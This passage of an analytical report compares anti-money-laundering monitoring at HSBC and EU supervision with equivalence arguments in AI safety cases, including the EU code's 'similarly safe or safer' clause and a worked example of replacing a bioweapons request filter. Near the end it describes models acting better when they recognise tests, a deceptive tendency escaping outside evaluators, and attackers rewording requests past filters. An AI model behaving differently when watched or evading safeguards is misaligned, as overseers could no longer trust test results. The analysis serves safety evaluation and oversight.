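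A supervisor could check whether HSBC's old rules covered a risk by looking for a rule about it, and the FCA found several risks with no rule. This check is harder with the learned system. Franses explained that a bank can easily link rapid movement of funds to a particular rule, but has trouble proving that a model covers it. Proving this is even harder when a regulator asks about a risk that the bank has never found among its customers.

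HSBC responded by arguing from the risks it knew. Franses said the bank had to show the regulator that the model performed so well on these that it would also perform well on risks it had not encountered. He did not name the regulator or say whether it was convinced. Katkov reports that the system detected misuse of business loans without a specific model for it, which gives the argument some support. But one success does not establish a general ability, and a new kind of laundering may look nothing like the old ones. A better test would be to remove every known case of one kind, such as money mules, from the training data, retrain the model and see how many of those cases it finds. If it found 85 per cent with those examples and 80 per cent without them, the argument would be strong. If it found only 20 per cent without them, the bank would need a rule for new risks.

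The FCA also complained about missing data, which affects the learned system differently. Franses said that the learned system copes better with a missing transaction, because a customer's longer history can keep the score high enough to raise an alert. But staff are less likely to notice the fault, because the number of alerts may hardly change, whereas under rules it soon drops. HSBC has added checks for this reason. If HSBC had moved to a learned system in 2010 with the same careless attitude to data, the gaps might have been even harder to find.

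### What supervisors have made public

When the FCA fined HSBC, it also credited the bank for investing in new technology. In a passage that Harrop quotes, it recognised the importance of innovation and noted "the commitment already made by HSBC" to market-leading technologies. The learned system had then been monitoring British retail customers for less than six months, so the FCA could not yet have seen a full year of results.

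In Hong Kong, the HKMA described a global bank whose figures match HSBC's, but did not specify what evidence the bank's regulators had accepted. The HKMA's earlier *Bulletin on Regtech Use Case* (2023) covers a different system, though the two are easy to confuse. That system is a product from another company, Featurespace, which HSBC's insurance business uses for monitoring. The bulletin also includes a disclaimer that the HKMA "does not endorse any use cases".

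Supervisors usually keep a bank's test results confidential, with good reason. Launderers could exploit a list of weaknesses, and banks might be less open if they expected their answers to be published. Supervisors do publish penalties, so outsiders can learn about a system's failures in detail but hear about its successes mostly from the bank. Outsiders also can't take a supervisor's silence as approval, since the FCA published its findings on HSBC's rules more than three and a half years after the period they covered.

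The vendor, the supervisor and the trade press probably all rely on HSBC's own figures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent confirmations would be. Google Cloud's product page advertises "nearly 2-4x" more confirmed suspicious activity and attributes the measurement to HSBC. *4 Ways Hong Kong Banks Fight Financial Crime Using AI* (Rowena, 2026) gives the same range as the result of the HKMA's unnamed bank. Two other customers, the Brazilian bank Bradesco and the digital bank Lunar, praised the product at its launch but gave no detection figures.

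A supervisor could improve on this without helping criminals by publishing how many of one past year's reported cases both systems had found and how many each had found alone. It could group the cases into broad categories and leave out any thresholds. It would also have to state whether it had checked the bank's count.

### Results since 2025

HSBC's more recent figures add little evidence about missed cases. In October 2025 its head of financial crime risk models, Nish Ranatunga, said the bank was finding more than twice as many reportable cases as under its rules and "doing it four times faster" (O’Donogue, 2025, *How Google AI tech helped HSBC revolutionize its AML system*). This suggests the gain lasted beyond the first year, when a new system may still be finding old cases. But Ranatunga gave no period or market, so he may have been repeating the earlier result.

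Speed is also hard to compare between sources. Franses said HSBC found crime up to 80 per cent faster in some cases, which would mean five times as fast if he meant the time had fallen by 80 per cent. May wrote that the bank now detected suspicious accounts within eight days of the first alert. This average is useful for customers who trigger an alert, but it leaves out those who never do.

In June 2026, HSBC (2026) announced a wider partnership with Google Cloud, under which it will use generative AI and AI agents to detect risk earlier. It expects to intervene twice as fast, but published no new detection results. Fourteen months earlier, Franses had said the bank was keeping generative AI out of its investigations so that human experts remained accountable for them.

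## European Union findings on compliance technology

While HSBC published its own successes, European supervisors have published evidence from failures at many institutions. In July 2025 the European Banking Authority (EBA), which then coordinated the European Union's supervisors on money laundering, examined the serious compliance failures that supervisors had reported to its database. Improper use of compliance technology seemed to be at least part of the cause in more than half of the submissions, according to the EBA's *Opinion of the European Banking Authority on money laundering and terrorist financing* (2025). This is limited evidence against replacing rules with learned systems, because the EBA did not separate the two and did not count the institutions that used the technology without trouble.

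### Where the figure comes from

The EBA issued such an opinion every two years. For this one, it sent a questionnaire to 58 supervisors in the EU and neighbouring countries, and 52 replied. It also used EuReCA, a database in which supervisors record the serious ("material") weaknesses they find in institutions' controls against money laundering. The "more than half" figure comes from EuReCA, and most of the detail about what went wrong comes from the questionnaire.

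The EBA worded the finding in three ways. The opinion refers to more than half of the submissions. The attached report refers to more than half of the institutions that supervisors reported in 2023 and 2024, and counts 277 material weaknesses involving the technology. The press release, *A careless use of innovative compliance products can lead to money laundering* (2025), refers to over half of the failures. These shares can differ widely. If supervisors report four banks with three weaknesses each, and three of the banks each have one weakness involving technology, then technology is involved at 75 per cent of the banks but in only 25 per cent of the weaknesses. The wording about institutions is the most specific and probably the safest to quote.

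The EBA calls this technology RegTech, which it defines as technology-enabled innovation for regulatory, compliance and reporting requirements. The term covers software for checking new customers, screening names against sanctions lists and monitoring transactions. A bank with excellent monitoring could therefore be among the failures because of a poor identity-checking app, and a rule-based system bought from a vendor could count too. The EBA does not say how many of the 277 weaknesses concerned monitoring, or how many involved machine learning. Few can have involved general-purpose AI, because in autumn 2024 only around 10 per cent of EU banks were even testing it for uses such as anti-money-laundering work.

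### Bought systems that nobody adjusted

The questionnaire asked supervisors how serious they considered various risks of using RegTech.

| Problem | Supervisors who called the risk significant or very significant |
|---|---|
| Outsourcing | 55% |
| Automation without adequate safeguards | 46% |
| Lack of in-house skills | 36% |
| Poor testing, poor explainability, or no proof that the system works | about a third |
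| Many institutions relying on a few products | 32% |

These are shares of supervisors, not banks, so a supervisor with a dozen institutions counts as much as one with a thousand. The fourth row matters most for an equivalence claim, because a bank that cannot show its system works also cannot show that it works as well as the old one.

The EBA also criticized off-the-shelf products that did not suit the institutions using them. For example, a vendor's rule that raises an alert at five transfers above €5,000 in a week will flag a large share of customers at a bank for building firms but hardly any at a bank for students. The same fault can be harder to notice in a learned system. If the vendor trained it on salaried customers and the bank serves migrant workers who send most of their pay abroad, it may give ordinary customers high risk scores. If analysts then fall behind on the alerts and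 the bank raises the cutoff from 0.8 to 0.95, it will miss the suspicious customers who scored in between.

When many banks buy the same product, they may share its blind spots. A launderer whose scheme gets past one bank's monitoring can then repeat it at the others. Good results from thirty banks using one vendor's model are not thirty independent tests, because a pattern the model misses will be absent from all thirty sets of results.

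Some of the faults have little to do with software. The EBA reviewed a small number of supervisory colleges for financial technology firms. In each college, the supervisors of one cross-border institution share information. The EBA found that the firms often had too few staff to handle their alerts, and that some staff lacked the skill to analyse them. Fast-growing firms seemed particularly exposed to both problems. U.S. Bank capped its alerts because it had too few investigators, but a European supervisor could reasonably have recorded the caps as improper use of technology.

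### Why half of the failures is not a failure rate

The EBA's figure is the share of failed institutions that used the technology, so it depends heavily on how common the technology is. A failure rate would instead be the share of the technology's users that failed. The fact that nearly all road accidents involve licensed drivers, for example, is not a reason to think that licences make driving more dangerous.

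Suppose supervisors report 100 of 1,000 institutions for serious failures, and 55 of those cases involve technology. For simplicity, suppose also that the other 45 institutions used no such technology.

| Institutions using the technology | Failure rate among users | Failure rate among the others |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 6% | 45% |
| 550 | 10% | 10% |
| 200 | 28% | 6% |

Technology features in 55 per cent of the failures in every row, but depending on how many banks use it, users might be seven times less likely to fail than non-users or five times more likely. The first row is probably closest to reality, because most banks already use some software for this work. The real comparison is less clear, because some of the banks behind the other 45 per cent of failures would also have used technology and failed for other reasons.

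EuReCA also contains only the weaknesses that supervisors found. An automated system keeps records of its settings and alerts, which an inspector can check much more easily than the judgement of a clerk who reads statements, and this would make technology look worse than it is. But an inspector who doesn't understand a model may overlook its faults. Supervisors also inspect some institutions more closely than others. They are more likely to inspect a large bank with risky customers, and such a bank is also more likely to own advanced software.

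The EBA reported that the risk remaining after controls had been falling at banks, and credited better supervision and more effective controls. This is some evidence that technology was not generally making things worse, but it does not show that technology caused the improvement.

The data for the missing comparison would not be hard to collect. At every inspection, including those that find no material weakness, a supervisor could record the result and whether the institution's monitoring was manual, rule-based or learned. Riskier banks may choose different systems from safer ones, so the best comparison would be between similar institutions, or within one institution before and after it changed systems. Even this would measure only how often inspectors find fault with a system, not how much laundering it misses.

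### What the 2027 regulation requires

The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, which replaces much of the current national law, applies directly in every member state from 10 July 2027. Article 26 requires a bank to check that a customer's transactions fit what it knows about the customer, and to detect those that need closer analysis. The article sets no detection rate and does not require the bank to use either rules or models.

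The EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation adds to the GDPR's requirements on automated processing, according to Nonnemann in *How the EU's new AML regulation will change personal data processing*. Article 76(5) allows a bank to base decisions on automated processes, including AI, under three conditions. The system may use only data that the bank obtained through the customer checks the regulation requires. A human must be meaningfully involved in decisions to accept, refuse or keep a customer, to carry out or refuse a one-off transaction, or to check a customer more or less strictly. The customer must also be able to ask for an explanation of the decision and challenge it, unless it concerns a suspicious transaction report.

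These conditions mostly protect people whom the system flags. If a model scores an alert at 0.03 and closes it, the bank has not refused anyone, Article 76(5) does not require human intervention, and the customer has no reason to complain. As in the Hague court's ruling on bunq, a person reviews the possible false positives, while the algorithm may handle the possible missed cases alone.

The limit on data could affect comparisons between systems. If a bank tested its model in 2026 with purchased marketing data that it is barred from using after July 2027, it would have to remove that data and test the model again, because the earlier results would no longer describe the system it is running.

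### AMLA's guidance on monitoring

Under the June draft of AMLA's monitoring guidelines, as CMS describe it, institutions should consider whether machine learning or other advanced tools would improve their detection. When they review their monitoring, they should take into account its actual performance, the outcomes of earlier reports and new kinds of laundering. AMLA may have changed these details before it published the final version on 2 December 2026.

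Several provisions address the faults the EBA found. Institutions should validate a vendor's default settings before adopting them, according to PayTechLaw's *AMLA Consults on Guidelines for the Ongoing Monitoring of Business Relationships* (2026). Under that provision, the bank for migrant workers would have had to test the 0.8 cutoff on its own customers. Institutions also should not rely on an outside system for important monitoring decisions if they don't understand it well enough.

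It is less clear whether AMLA wants a comparison with the old system. AMLA expects a transition and validation framework for a material change, and a sensible one would include a parallel run. But neither CMS nor PayTechLaw mentions a duty to run one, a margin for lost cases or a sample of customers without alerts. A bank could validate its new model on reports that came from the old rules and call the framework complete. AMLA could prevent this by also requiring the bank to list the reported cases that only the old system would have caught and explain what it did about them.

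AMLA published a second set of guidelines on the same day, about how institutions assess their own risks. *Risque anti-blanchiment*, in the Luxembourg outlet Paperjam, reports that the guidelines will require institutions to demonstrate how their controls reduce the risk of laundering. This test is harder than matching the old system because it also exposes cases that both systems miss, but it will mean little unless supervisors ask for an estimate of those cases.

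Payment firms also wanted more precision. The Electronic Money Association's *EMA response to Consultation Paper on the Draft Guidelines on ongoing monitoring* (2026) called the paragraph on data testing too general and asked for minimum outcomes and the scope and frequency of tests. It also asked to what extent advanced tools were becoming mandatory, and argued that a small firm should be allowed to decide that rules or manual checks are enough. AMLA's wording seems milder than Hong Kong's request for a board-approved plan, but a firm that has to consider AI may well feel some pressure to buy it.

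The association's position on vendors is weaker. The draft does not require full technical interpretability, and the association wanted AMLA to confirm that institutions do not need access to source code, model parameters or training data. A bank can manage without the code, but it needs to know in some detail where the training labels came from, because a model trained only on other banks' rule-based alerts may have the same gaps as those rules.

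The draft also distinguishes checks before, during and after a payment. Dutch banks monitor transactions afterwards, according to *AI Machine learning in transaction monitoring*, a paper by the Dutch Banking Association (NVB), and the Electronic Money Association says most payment firms do the same. Timing can affect how two systems compare. If €2,900 arrives in an account and leaves an hour later, a check on the first payment may find nothing odd, while a check that evening will find both payments. A system that checks payments in advance could catch fewer launderers than the one it replaces and still stop more money, so a bank should state in its equivalence claim when each system checks a payment.

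### How the AI Act classifies monitoring

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, places its heaviest continuing duties on high-risk systems. Annex III of the act, as adopted in 2024, lists high-risk uses. The list includes assessing whether a person is creditworthy, with an exception for systems that detect financial fraud, but not banks' monitoring for money laundering. A learned monitoring system is therefore normally not high-risk, though it probably would be if a bank also used its scores to decide who gets a loan.

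Annex III covers several uses by the police or on their behalf. The case for counting a bank's search for criminals as police work is not very strong, because banks monitor under a legal duty of their own. The act's recitals also exclude financial intelligence units from the police category when they analyse information as an administrative task, and it would be strange to treat banks, which send the reports, more strictly than the units that receive them.

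A separate provision bans systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. Monitoring examines actual payments, so the ban should not normally apply. A model that relied mainly on age, nationality and postcode would be much harder to defend.

High-risk status would impose duties on data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy, but it would not require a bank to compare its model with the rules the model replaces. The classification therefore matters less than one might expect for claims that the model is as safe as those rules.

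### The call to ban automated profiling

In its response to AMLA's consultation, the Dutch foundation Privacy First (2026) called for a complete ban on automated risk profiling in the fight against crime. It argued that there is no evidence that banks' work against money laundering is effective, citing a March 2026 report by the Netherlands Court of Audit, "Significant consequences, unknown benefits" (title translated).

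The benefits may be large even though they are unknown, and the benefits of rules and human judgement are just as uncertain. Privacy First also wants to prohibit all institutions from using digital tools to track down criminals. That ban would presumably cover the $30,000 cash rule. A bank that handles millions of payments a day could not replace its tools with clerks.

But Privacy First is right about a harm that equivalence claims usually leave out. It points to evidence that the Dutch system has led to discrimination against groups including people with foreign-sounding names, and a new system could make this worse without changing any of the usual totals. Suppose a bank has 80,000 honest customers in one group and 20,000 in another, and its rules wrongly flag 2 per cent of each group, 2,000 people in all. A learned system that flags 1 per cent of the larger group and 6 per cent of the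 smaller one also flags 2,000. The ratio of the two systems' overall false-positive rates is exactly 1, although honest customers in the smaller group are now three times as likely as before to face questions about their money. The bank can detect this by comparing false-alarm rates between groups during the parallel run, if it may lawfully use the data needed to tell the groups apart.

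## Equivalence arguments in AI safety cases

Developers of AI models also make equivalence claims. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, such as help with biological weapons. A 2025 code of practice lets them skip part of that work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an accepted one. A developer can use the same kind of comparison in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

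### Claim, argument, evidence and doubt

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, and the method has since spread to aircraft, cars and high-rise buildings. Anthropic and Google DeepMind, two leading AI developers, have included it in their safety policies. A small example shows the parts. A developer runs a chatbot behind a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons:

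| Part | In the example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The chatbot will not give the public dangerous help with biological weapons |
| Argument | People get such help only by asking for it, the filter reads every request, and it blocks nearly all the dangerous ones |
| Evidence | Test results, records of blocked requests, reports from people who tried to get past the filter |
| Doubt | Testers may not have thought of the wording that a determined attacker will use |

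Developers leave out the argument more easily than any other part of a safety case. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published framework for resting the claim that an AI system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack directly on evidence, with no argument linking the two. If a model fails 50 hacking tasks, someone still has to argue that a real attacker would need to do something at least as hard as those tasks.

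A safety case also has to be about outcomes. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), showing that a design meets a standard or that the developer used the best available tests is not enough. This requirement is stricter than American bank supervision, where a good process can excuse a missed case.

A developer who uses equivalence in a safety case argues that the old system was safe enough and that the new one is at least as safe in the same use, so the new one is also safe enough. Nearly all the testing goes into the comparison, but the conclusion depends just as much on the old system having been safe enough, which banks seldom established for their rules.

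### GAMAB, the railway version

Railway engineers have used equivalence arguments for decades. One is GAMAB, short for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, French for "overall at least as good". A European railway risk assessment method adopted in 2009 includes it as one of three ways to justify a significant change, according to Global Railway Review. A railway can follow established codes of practice, compare the new system with an equivalent reference system, or, if neither is possible, estimate the risk explicitly. *Training in Budapest Technical University on CSM-RA* (Castellani, 2017) shows an independent assessment alongside all three.

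French law requires metros and trams to follow a principle closely related to GAMAB. STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), a guide from the state's technical service for ski lifts and guided transport, gives the most detailed account of how to apply it. A reference system must have run for at least two years without an accident or near-accident that revealed a safety defect. It must also resemble the new system in function and operating conditions, so a tram cannot serve as the reference for a metro. The operator must show that it has found every difference between the two systems, and then assess each one.

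Other provisions stop operators from abusing the comparison. An operator with an accepted reference system must still identify where standards have changed since that system was designed, and either meet the current standards or justify the gap. Equivalence to a system with an unsatisfactory safety record does not count. An operator also cannot offset a higher risk of collective accidents, such as derailments, with a lower risk of individual ones, such as trams hitting pedestrians. In the invented bank's parallel run, by contrast, extra catches in other categories hid a large drop in terrorist-financing catches.

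The guide calls for explicit risk analysis of innovations because they have no reference system. It defines an innovation as a technical difference from the reference that is significant and not covered by any standard. By that definition, a learned system that replaces written rules would probably need explicit risk analysis to prove its safety, rather than a comparison with a reference system.

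### "Similarly safe or safer" in the EU code

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) contains the EU's provision. The European Commission says the chapter concerns only the small number of companies with the most advanced models. Following it is one way to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, but it is not conclusive proof. A developer makes the comparison separately for each large-scale risk, such as cyberattacks or loss of control over a model.

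The reference model must meet three conditions. First, it must either have gone through the code's full risk assessment, been found acceptable and been reported to the EU's AI Office, or have been on the market before the code was published on 10 July 2025. Second, the developer must know enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards. Under the code, a developer is assumed to know enough about models it built itself. Third, there must be no other reasonable grounds to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

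The new model must meet three more conditions. First, the developer must foresee no materially different way for it to cause the harm. Second, it must score no higher than the reference model on any relevant lightweight benchmark, apart from a negligible margin of error and minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. Third, the developer must know of no difference in design, behaviour or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk. The developer must also add "a sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty in these judgements, but the code does not specify a figure.

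| Usual duty | If the new model qualifies |
|---|---|
| Have independent outsiders evaluate the model | Not required for that risk |
| Give outside evaluators free access after release | Not required for that risk |
| Update the report on a top model every six months | Not required if it qualifies for every identified risk |
| Publish a summary of the report where safety requires it | Not required |

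The developer still has to identify the risks, run the benchmarks and justify the comparison to the AI Office. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a research organisation that evaluates AI models, also has the developer monitor for unexpected behaviour. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. That is a long time to leave a model on the market after its main safety argument has failed, although the developer still has a general duty to act on unacceptable risks.

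A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, called the clause "pretty broad ranging" and said it helps keep the code focused on the most advanced models. This focus is sensible because outside evaluators are scarce and weaker models seldom need them as much. But the benchmark test mainly measures what a model can do. A model with slightly lower scores and a greater tendency to deceive its users would fail the test only if the developer already knew about the tendency. If the model passes, the developer no longer has to invite the outside evaluators, who are the outsiders most likely to discover it.

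The exception for older models is also weak, since a model released before July 2025 can be a reference without having passed any assessment under the code. This exception matters less each month, because few new models score as low as those of early 2025. The code also sets no minimum period of use, whereas French trams need two years of service to be used as a reference. A two-year minimum would rule out nearly every useful reference model, but requiring a few months of recorded use would be reasonable.

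### Developers that argue from an earlier model

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 5 (30 June 2026) contains an equivalence argument. Anthropic had earlier decided that its stronger model, Claude Mythos 5, could not automate AI research to a dangerous degree, because Anthropic had seen no lasting doubling in the pace of progress due to AI and Mythos 5 did not seem close to replacing senior researchers. Sonnet 5 did worse than Mythos 5 on all five research tasks that Anthropic reported, so Anthropic argued that both conclusions "carry over directly" to Sonnet 5.

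This argument is good, because a model that is weaker at everything relevant should not cross a threshold that a stronger one has not reached. Anthropic's reasoning on biological weapons needs more care. It found Sonnet 5 comparable to Claude Opus 4.8 and repeated its conclusion about that model. Because Sonnet 5 was not at the frontier, Anthropic ran only automated tests, with no sessions with expert attackers or trials with human participants. If the earlier conclusion was wrong, these tests were unlikely to reveal it. A month later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compared that model with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had rated very low in alignment risk, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions.

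OpenAI also compares new models with their predecessors. Its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports how often the model avoided forbidden content in eight categories of difficult prompts. The card calls the model "comparable" to GPT-5.3 Instant in every category except gore and sexual content, because the other differences were not statistically significant. But the score for hate fell from 90.4 to 82.7 per cent, so the model would have failed a non-inferiority test with a 5 per cent margin.

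OpenAI designed the test to be hard and ran it without the extra safeguards that protect users, so these scores do not describe ordinary conversations. For the older models, it used scores from their latest versions, which may differ from the versions it first released. This comparison is fair to the new model, but the baseline needs a version number and a date because it changes over time.

### Replacing a filter, step by step

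Learned classifiers already guard some public models. According to *Behold Mythos!*, classifiers screen prompts to Claude Fable 5 for topics such as biology and cybersecurity, and Fable 5 refuses flagged requests or hands them to a weaker model. The developer and all the figures in the following example are invented.

An AI developer uses a fixed filter that blocks any request matching one of 3,000 written patterns about biological weapons. It annoys biology students and misses dangerous requests in unusual wording. The developer wants to replace it with a learned classifier that blocks requests scoring above a cutoff.

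The developer starts with the baseline filter, spending a month improving its patterns before freezing that version and asking outside testers to attack it. If they get through in ten minutes, matching the filter is weak evidence that the classifier is safe, and the developer has to argue for the classifier on other grounds. The developer also records which model sits behind the filter, because a missed request does more harm if a more capable model answers it.

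The developer then sets two margins. The classifier must catch at least 95 per cent as many dangerous requests as the filter. For the gravest requests, those detailed enough to help someone cause mass deaths, the classifier must catch every one that the filter catches, unless another safeguard covers it.

In a 30-day parallel run, both systems screen 100 million conversations. The developer blocks whatever either system flags so that the test doesn't give anyone dangerous help. People often reword a blocked request and try again, so the developer counts only the first dangerous request in each conversation to avoid counting one person many times. Reviewers judge the flagged requests without knowing which system flagged them.

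| Flagged by | Conversations with a dangerous request |
|---|---|
| Both | 900 |
| Classifier only | 500 |
| Filter only | 100 |
| Neither | unknown |

The classifier caught 1,400 and the filter 1,000. The ratio is 1.40, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.34 to 1.46, so the classifier easily passes the first margin.

The second margin depends on the 100 cases that only the filter caught. In 70 of them, the dangerous request was near the end of a long document, and the classifier had read only the beginning. After the developer fixes this and reruns the same conversations, the classifier flags 65 of the 70. Another 20 were in a language that barely appeared in the classifier's training data, so the developer keeps the filter's patterns for that language. Nobody can explain why the classifier missed the remaining five long documents or the last ten cases, and two of these 15 are among the most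 serious.

The classifier therefore fails the second margin by itself, so the developer keeps the 200 patterns that caught the unexplained cases and runs them beside it. This choice is easier than a bank's, because a few hundred patterns cost almost nothing to run, while a bank pays an analyst to review every extra alert. Keeping the patterns also fits a principle of British safety law, that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. As Feakins and colleagues explain, an organisation may accept a remaining risk when the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The cost of keeping 200 patterns is clearly not grossly disproportionate, so this exception would not justify dropping them.

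Next, reviewers read a random sample of 30,000 conversations that neither system flagged, and find nothing dangerous. As many as 10,000 of the 100 million conversations could still have contained a dangerous request that both systems missed, so the classifier may have caught anywhere from 12 to 93 per cent of dangerous conversations. To lower that limit to 150, reviewers would have to read 2 million conversations without finding a case. The developer does better to concentrate part of the sample on biology and on scores just below the cutoff. It can also have specialists write several hundred dangerous requests without seeing either system, and count how many each system blocks.

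Before launch, the developer writes down the conditions for going back to the full filter. One condition is that testers find a wording that repeatedly gets past the classifier but that the filter would have blocked. Another is that the number of blocked requests halves from one week to the next without explanation. The engineer on duty can switch back without asking a manager. Switching back is easier here than at a bank, whose old system needs data on the payments made while it was off. A fixed filter checks each request as it arrives, so it can start again within minutes.

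### What carries over from banking

The need to justify the baseline applies fully to AI safety cases. U.S. Bank's alert caps and HSBC's neglected thresholds show how poor an established system can be, and the French guide, written for a different industry, contains the same rule. Lost cases also need to be explained. The example's ratio of 1.40 would have looked just as good if nobody had noticed that the classifier was ignoring the end of long documents.

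Records that outsiders can check are at least as important for AI. HSBC's published totals leave out the cases that only its rules caught, and AI developers' reports have similar gaps. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, concluded that the system card overstated how far others could verify its results and understated how serious some safety regressions were. It found similar limitations in reports by OpenAI and Google.

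Under the EU code, developers keep their documentation for at least ten years and give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples help a reader understand a test but can't confirm its result, because if reviewers had misjudged one request in ten, five samples would contain no mistake 59 per cent of the time. The AI Office can ask for more, and for an equivalence claim it should ask for the verdict on every case where the two systems disagreed. In the example that is 600 conversations, which a small team could read in a week or two. The AI Office could learn a great deal from these conversations without understanding the model, just as a supervisor can build a case against a bank from customers' files without understanding the bank's model.

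### What makes the comparison weaker for AI

A single missed case can matter far more for a chatbot than for a bank. A launderer who escapes an alert in March may trigger one in April, and the bank can still report the earlier payments, but a chatbot cannot take back an answer. One proposed definition of catastrophic harm, which Feakins and colleagues cite, starts at billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. If one request in the gravest class could lead to harm on that scale, 400 extra catches among lesser requests do not make up for missing it, so a ratio is the wrong measure for that class. But one answer is rarely enough to make a weapon. An attacker would probably need many answers as well as materials and skill, which gives the developer more chances to notice.

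Attackers also adapt faster than launderers. A chatbot's user sees a refusal at once and can try another wording within seconds, whereas a customer may never learn that a payment raised an alert. The example's parallel run measured first attempts, mostly by people who had at most learned to avoid the old filter. It provides little evidence of how the classifier would perform over a month in which thousands of people share tricks against it. To measure that, the developer needs testers who attack both systems for the same number of hours and change their approach as they learn. OpenAI ran a test of this kind on GPT-5.5 Instant, with simulated attackers who adapted during the conversation. The model did worse than its predecessor, though OpenAI treated the result as provisional because it was still changing the test.

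A new AI model may also have abilities that the reference model lacked, even if it is weaker on average. In one of Anthropic's tests, models looked for flaws in open-source software and tried to exploit them, scoring from 0 to 1 on each target. Sonnet 5 failed to score on 45.5 per cent of targets and Opus 4.8 on 38.5 per cent, so Anthropic judged Sonnet 5 slightly less capable. But Opus 4.8 never scored above 0.6, while Sonnet 5 reached 0.8 on two targets. Two results among about 830 targets may be luck, but an attacker needs only one working exploit, so a developer should compare the best results as well as the averages. This risk has no real counterpart in transaction monitoring, because a new monitoring model does not gain the ability to launder money.

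The most unusual difficulty is that a model may behave better when it can tell it is being tested. Suppose an old model misbehaves in 2 per cent of cases, both in tests and in real use. A new model recognises half of the tests and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves in 4 per cent of all other cases. Both models score 2 per cent in testing, although the new one misbehaves twice as often in real use. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal workings seemed largely to distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic saw only modest effects on behaviour and thought it unlikely that these had significantly undermined its conclusions. It based some tests on real sessions to reduce the problem. A parallel run on live requests avoids most of the problem, and a small classifier that only produces a score probably does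 not have it at all.

### The case for comparing

The filter example provides the best argument for equivalence claims, because a 30-day run measured the improvement well but barely measured the detection rate. A regulator that insisted on an absolute detection rate would either get a very uncertain estimate or leave the worse filter in place while the developer read 2 million conversations.

Comparison also saves effort for the work that needs it. Railway operators like it because they do not have to prove the same brakes safe twice. If Anthropic had repeated every expert trial for a model weaker than one it had already assessed, the experts would have had less time for its strongest model.

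Comparing a new system with the old one cannot show that the old one was safe enough. The comparison can also become what safety engineers call paper safety, an exercise that approves a decision someone has already made. Feakins and colleagues make a related criticism of AI safety cases in general. They argue that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not merely because the aircraft didn't crash in tests, whereas AI developers rely heavily on testing the finished model. An equivalence argument can increase this reliance on tests by reducing the question to whether two sets of scores match.

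### Small losses over several replacements

A more serious objection is that losses can multiply when developers repeat the comparison. A 5 per cent margin seems modest for one replacement, but if each developer compares a new filter only with its immediate predecessor, every filter can catch only 95 per cent as much as the one before. The last column assumes that the original filter caught 90 per cent of dangerous requests.

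| Replacements | Catches compared with the original | Dangerous requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10% |
| 1 | 95% | 15% |
| 2 | 90% | 19% |
| 3 | 86% | 23% |
| 4 | 81% | 27% |
| 5 | 77% | 30% |

Although each replacement was judged as good as the one before it, the fifth misses three times as many dangerous requests as the original. AI developers can reach a fifth replacement quickly because they release new models every few months, while banks may keep a monitoring system for a decade.

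The table shows the worst case. Many replacements are improvements, and a filter that is exactly 5 per cent worse would pass a proper non-inferiority test only about once in 40 attempts. But with enough data, a filter that is 3 per cent worse would nearly always pass, and five such replacements in a row would leave 86 per cent of the original performance. Developers who accept any difference that is not statistically significant have less protection, because a small test can fail to detect a much larger loss.

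OpenAI's figures show that scores can drift in this way. On difficult prompts about sexual content involving minors, four successive Instant models avoided forbidden answers 92.4, 90.8, 84.5 and 81.0 per cent of the time. OpenAI did not flag the last drop as significant, but the failure rate rose from 7.6 to 19 per cent across the four models. Some of this rise may be chance, and other scores, including the one for nonviolent crime, improved over the same period. The card prints the scores for all four models side by side, so readers can see the drift. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) likewise names a predecessor, GPT-5.2 Thinking, as the main baseline.

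A developer can prevent losses from accumulating by comparing every new system with both the original and the latest one, and by limiting the total loss allowed across all replacements. The developer has to keep the original filter working and add new kinds of attack to the test, because a filter could maintain its score on old requests while missing new ones. The French guide also requires each new tram to take account of current standards, so the requirement can rise even if the reference system is old.

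The EU code may already prevent long chains of comparisons, depending on how the AI Office reads it. A reference model must have "completed the full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process" unless it predates the code. A model that skipped outside evaluation because it resembled an earlier one has arguably not completed the full process, so it could not serve as the reference for the next model. A developer could reply that an exempt model has completed everything the process required of it. The AI Office should adopt the stricter reading, so that each new model is compared directly with one that was fully assessed.
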